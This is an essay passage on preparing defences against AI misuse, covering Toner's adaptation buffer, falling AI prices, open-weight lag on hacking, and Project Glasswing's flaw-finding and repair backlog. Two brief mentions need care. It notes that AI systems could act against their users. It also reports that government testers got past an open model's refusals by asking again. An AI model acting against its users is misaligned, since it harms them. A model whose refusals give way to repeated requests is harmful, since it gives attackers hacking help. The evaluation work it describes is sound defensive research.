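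The essay counts a response as a success only if it restrains AI, so its conclusion is too pessimistic about many other defences. If an AI-assisted attack on a power company led every utility to practise restarting its grid by hand, that would be useful even if AI development carried on as before. Such practice would do little, though, against the danger the essay mainly addresses, AI more intelligent than all humans.

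An attack seems to get attention more for disrupting daily life than for being clever, so the one that finally gets attention may not be the one that best reveals the danger. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which left little impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

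Waiting for a warning event is a poor plan by itself. It works only if the event comes before the catastrophe, people identify the right cause, governments respond, and they finish the defence in time. If each of these has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the plan succeeds about 24% of the time. The 70% is invented for illustration. A government that has already drafted the law and built part of the defence would have better odds of responding and of finishing in time.

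Banking regulators prepared in this way after 2008. They now score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, so nobody has to argue for these measures during a crisis. Chatham House recommends similar preparation for AI, including agreements that countries negotiate in advance and can activate quickly.

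Even a warning that leads to no treaty can produce an institution that others later copy. The inspection institute that American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island had no international role at first. After Chernobyl, operators around the world wanted something similar and used it as the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

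## Using the time before a dangerous ability spreads

A government that has not prepared for a danger from AI may still have time to do so. The first model with a dangerous ability usually belongs to one company, and months or years pass before everyone who wants the ability can get it. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. In 2026, some of the world's largest software companies had a chance to use one.

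### Why restricting access works only for a while

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), starts from the observation that the best AI model in the world costs more to build every year, but the cost of matching a given level of ability drops quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming chip in a laptop in a couple of years.

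A government that only wants to limit who can build the most advanced models can therefore do so for a long time, since few organisations can afford hundreds of thousands of chips. Keeping terrorists from getting AI help with smallpox is much harder, because the help they need stays the same while models that can give it become cheaper and more common.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive every year and catch a smaller share of the bombs.

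Toner concludes that governments should stop trying to permanently prevent such abilities from spreading, and should use the time before they spread to prepare defences. The test is the same as for any other defence, d + b + r < T, where T is now the time until the ability is widely available.

The buffer runs from when people can clearly see that an ability is coming to when it spreads. Developers can delay the spread by keeping their newest models private and holding back open versions. Researchers can start the buffer earlier by testing for abilities that are about to appear. Suppose an ability would spread six months after it first appears, and the defence takes 14 months to prepare. If tests give five months' warning before the ability appears, and developers hold back open versions for an extra four months, defenders have 15 months. With only one of these measures, they would have at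 most 11.

In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already started for AI that could help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do this. The Active Site trial that summer found no clear benefit to beginners in the laboratory, so Toner may have dated the start too early. That mistake does little harm if people spend the extra months on work that has to happen anyway.

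She acknowledges that her argument has limits. If AI progresses very fast, several dangers could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances in that case. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. And overhauling the security of power and water companies may take too long.

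The argument also doesn't cover AI systems that act against their users. People have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer also depends on the first copy being held by people who won't misuse it, and if the model itself is dangerous, the danger begins with that copy no matter who holds it.

### How fast the buffer shrinks

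The falling price of using AI gives some idea of how fast an ability can spread. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

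If a price falls by a factor of k every year, the number of years it takes to fall a thousandfold is

ln(1,000) / ln(k)

With k = 13, the wait is 2.7 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of k from about 3 to 1,000, depending on the test and the level of performance, which would make the wait anything from about six years to one. The price also falls fastest at first, so most of the protection it gives is lost early. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about fivefold a year two years later.

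These figures are only a rough guide to who can obtain a dangerous ability. They are prices for using a model, which may stay on a company's servers, where the company can refuse requests or ban users. Toner's argument concerns the cost of building an equally able model, which may fall at a different rate. Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for a long project. As one reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out, the full price of real work includes failed attempts and paying someone to check the results.

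Price may hardly matter to an attacker. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's leading models of late 2025 and early 2026. Cutting that to $5 would make such an attack affordable to very few more people. A model that attackers could download and run without safeguards would make far more difference.

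AISI has measured how long hacking ability takes to spread from private to open-weight models. The best open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed about as well as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards made little difference in these tests. One open model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times.

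Open models may take longer to catch up after a sudden jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict when open models will catch up. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would have matched them between August and November. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the strongest open model they had seen, still far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. But it helped with such attacks without refusing.

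Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a home computer trailed the leading models by a year or less on general tests. Work on a defence that takes five years to build therefore has to start long before the ability it guards against exists.

### Restricting access or building resilience

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a strategy for keeping dangerous AI away from malicious users. In her summary, governments would track advanced chips, companies would lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and developers would build in safeguards. Much of the reasoning is hard to dispute, and Toner accepts it. Some people would carry out a mass attack if they could, a single success might kill millions, and no country is ready. But she disagrees that indefinite restriction is the answer.

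The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A ban on nuclear weapons is at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and other countries can match the leading models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models and ban open ones, and might end up controlling what researchers publish. These controls could still fail after a single discovery that made training much cheaper, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

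They point to the early internet, where computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, paying people who reported flaws, and getting better at sending out fixes. Programs that find flaws automatically have been freely available for years, and defenders use them heavily. Governments didn't restrict computers in response to the worms. The American government did try to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but had to give up, and the same encryption now protects online banking.

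The worms are a slightly awkward example. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that teenagers knocked major shopping sites offline. Society could tolerate the damage from attacks like those while it learned from them, but an engineered pandemic would do too much harm for that approach.

They also admit that resilience is hard to organise. A president can restrict a few AI companies fairly quickly, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not known for managing well. They see an advantage in resilience placing no burden on AI companies, but someone still has to do the work, and that may be a hospital technician or an unpaid programmer.

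The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. Toner supports keeping new models private for a while, and has found that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. Bernardi and colleagues also expect restrictions to weaken as training gets cheaper. Nearly all of them could therefore support holding back a dangerous model briefly and working hard on defences in the meantime.

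People would probably disagree about what to do if time ran out before the defences were ready. Someone who thinks a single attack could kill millions would want to extend the restrictions, even if they severely limited freedom. Someone who expects the restrictions to fail anyway would rather put the same effort into the defences. The right choice may differ between hacking and pandemics.

### Project Glasswing

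The first large attempt to use an adaptation buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The skill came with a general improvement in reasoning about code and working alone, rather than from training aimed at it. Given access to a program and a short instruction, the model could guess where the program might fail, test its guesses, and report a flaw along with a working attack.

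Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations got access. They could use the model to search their own software and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations.

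The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Anthropic then replaced Glasswing and an older programme with three levels of access for approved security teams, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

People have to confirm a flaw, write a fix and install it, ideally before an attacker finds the same flaw, so a count of flaws found doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Two evaluations from November 2026 covered different parts of this process and had very different conclusions.

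### The large companies

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tested whether early access had helped the companies that received it. The study draws on the public records of 177,104 software flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. It mainly compares 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic's terms barred all the Chinese companies from using its models.

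The method compares growth rates. Suppose that published flaws rose by 10% at the Chinese companies and by 142% at the Glasswing companies. Dividing 2.42 by 1.10 gives 2.2, so the method would attribute a 2.2-fold rise to early access. Mosk found a similar rise. The typical Glasswing company had been publishing 29 flaws a month, and early access added about 36. Serious flaws rose more, by about two and a half times. Mosk also added Russian companies to the comparison group, but the result stayed the same because there were only nine of them, with ten flaws in all.

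The extra work did not slow repairs. One test used flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from independent researchers and records when it reports them to companies. The Glasswing companies fixed these about as quickly as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Even before the launch, however, these companies had fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days.

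Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, changed where they looked for flaws. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies outside the project, though part of the drop may reflect a trend that had already begun.

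The share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. The share fell because the companies published more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If companies then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.64%.

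Mosk calls the decline suggestive and attributes most of it to this kind of dilution. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, but there is no sign that they exploited the extra ones. Exploited flaws are rare enough that Mosk could rule out a doubling in their number, but not a moderate rise or fall. The attacks of those six months may also have used flaws that hackers had found long before April, so any real reduction would show up later.

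The design has several other weaknesses.

- Anthropic chose the companies. They are among the biggest software makers in the world, with large security teams, and might have pulled ahead anyway. They show no such lead in the months before they received the model, which is some reassurance.
- Chinese companies are much smaller and follow different rules. They must report flaws to a ministry within two days and may not share details with most foreign organisations. Mosk found no sign that the rules or their use changed around the launch.
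- Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the rise was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison has to stop in May, before some of the 26 may have gained access. The gap with the Chinese companies was also smaller in those first two months.
- The companies' own staff accounted for only about a third of the rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled too, so better public AI tools, or more attention to these products, may explain part of it.
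- The records don't show whether customers installed the fixes.

There is fairly good evidence that early access helped these companies find and fix more flaws, but the factor of 2.2 could easily be too high. Nobody has yet shown that early access reduced attacks.

### The volunteers

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software. Much of this code runs inside commercial products, but its maintainers are often volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which only 217 were marked "fixed". In the two months before the November update, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the list.

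Anthropic (2026) publishes its own summary of the same work.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The 37,966 figure counts possible flaws, most of which no human had checked. Dividing 217 by it gives 0.6%, but maintainers could hardly fix flaws that nobody had told them about. They had fixed 629 of the 5,087 they had heard of, or about 12%. KIberblick, a German site about AI, explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck used the status labels in the detailed list, while the 629 includes every released fix that Anthropic knew of. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain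 the company's sharp tone.

Twelve per cent is still low, and Anthropic's figures also have problems. Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the findings. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

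Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were awaiting a decision. The curl code has had unusually careful attention for years, so a neglected project might yield more real flaws, but false reports would still take up its volunteers' time.

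VulnCheck's count can also make things look worse than they are. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates on the list and suspects that other people found many of those flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, some of them have probably been repaired but aren't included in the total of 217. But if other people can find the same flaws, attackers can too.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Mosk counted published flaws, while VulnCheck started from everything the models had flagged. Companies usually publish a flaw when they have a fix for it, so Mosk's records mostly cover fixed flaws and leave out those still waiting. In May, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, most of them still unpublished. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month for all 13 companies. The large companies may therefore also have had a long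 queue of unfixed flaws that outsiders could not see.

Private repairs have the opposite effect, because Microsoft or Cisco can fix a flaw in its own systems without telling anyone, and neither study would count the fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) shows how extensive these unreported repairs can be, if Anthropic's account is right.

Even with perfect records, the large companies would probably have done better. A company like Google has staff to fix flaws, tools to test the fixes, and a way to send updates to its users. If it receives 50 reports from an AI model, it can hire more people to deal with them. The maintainer of a small open-source project can receive as many reports from the same model, but may have only a free evening to work on them and cannot hire anyone to help.

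### The bottleneck is repair

A flaw has to pass through several stages before anyone is safer, and the slowest stage sets the pace:

flaws repaired per month = the smallest of (flaws found, flaws checked, fixes written, fixes installed)

Suppose a project finds two flaws a month and can fix five. If an AI model then finds 50 a month, the project will find 25 times as many flaws but fix only 2.5 times as many. The other 45 will join a backlog each month, and a model that found even more would only make the backlog grow faster.

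Anthropic's own numbers show such a queue. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known fixes on 22 May. By 2 November there were 5,087 reports and 629 known fixes. Between those dates, Anthropic sent an average of about 640 reports a month, and maintainers released just under 100 fixes a month. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports with no known fix, even if no more arrived. The actual backlog is smaller because some reports are duplicates or mistakes, and the pace may pick up because fixes always lag behind reports.

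Anthropic described the same bottleneck in its May update, saying that finding flaws had become far easier and that the limit was people's capacity to check, report and fix them. Yet the budget included up to $100 million for using the models and only $4 million for open-source security groups. People can use free model access to write fixes as well as find flaws, but someone who knows the project still has to make sure a fix doesn't break anything.

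More careful checking before reporting a flaw seems to help. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and sends maintainers a finding only after reproducing it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. This sample is far too small to settle the matter. Checking also takes time, but that work falls on the people who chose to look for flaws.

Deadlines may help less. Researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, which puts pressure on companies that delay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. Hurrying could be justified because attackers may soon have equally good models. But a volunteer who can't meet a 90-day deadline won't meet a 30-day one, and attackers can use the details once they are public.

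Installation can be slower still. Post-quantum cryptography standards, for example, were ready years before most organisations had adopted them. Keeping Mythos from Chinese companies that make routers and cameras made the model harder to misuse, but also left their products less protected. Homes and offices around the world use these products, and criminals already use large numbers of infected ones to attack other people.

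### The same problem in biology

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the closest equivalent in biology to fixing a software flaw. When a customer orders a genetic sequence, the supplier's software compares it with the sequences of dangerous organisms. If there is a match, staff find out who the customer is and what the order is for before shipping it.

Trusted researchers with an advanced AI model might also quickly find dozens of new ways to get a dangerous order past the software. To close those gaps, programmers would have to update the software without blocking thousands of harmless orders, every supplier would have to install the update, and staff would have to investigate the extra orders it flagged. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a week and flags 1% of them, or 100, and its staff can investigate 150 a week. If a more cautious program flags 5%, or 500, the supplier will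 have to delay 350 orders or let them through unchecked. Its staff would then be in much the same position as the maintainers of curl.

Partial success also protects people less than it does in software. A company that fixes its browser protects everyone who installs the update, whatever its competitors do. But an attacker can avoid the DNA suppliers that screen well. Even if all 36 suppliers that failed Esvelt's 2024 test had fixed their screening, an attacker could still buy from the two that passed if those two had since become careless.

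American screening rules have not been stable enough to get every supplier to comply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI provided for screening rules, which Toner mentions as a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the resulting screening framework. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening among the things governments should do.

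Researchers would also need a different way to report what they find. If a software company ignores a warning, publishing the flaw may force it to act, and it can send out a fix within days. But publishing a way to get a dangerous sequence past screening would give the method to every attacker at once, and some suppliers might take months to respond. A biological version of Glasswing would therefore need a private channel to all suppliers and someone with the power to make them use it.

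If screening fails, repair is even slower, because an antiviral that AI designs in a week still needs trials and manufacturing. This is partly why Toner suggests drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better monitoring for outbreaks.

Most of the slow steps in screening don't require an advanced model. A government can make screening compulsory, pay for enough staff to investigate alarms, and set up the private channel before anyone has found a new gap to report through it. AISI's lag of four to seven months applies to hacking and may not hold for biology. But if the lag in biology were similar, and an update took a year to reach the last supplier, the work would have to begin before the dangerous model existed.
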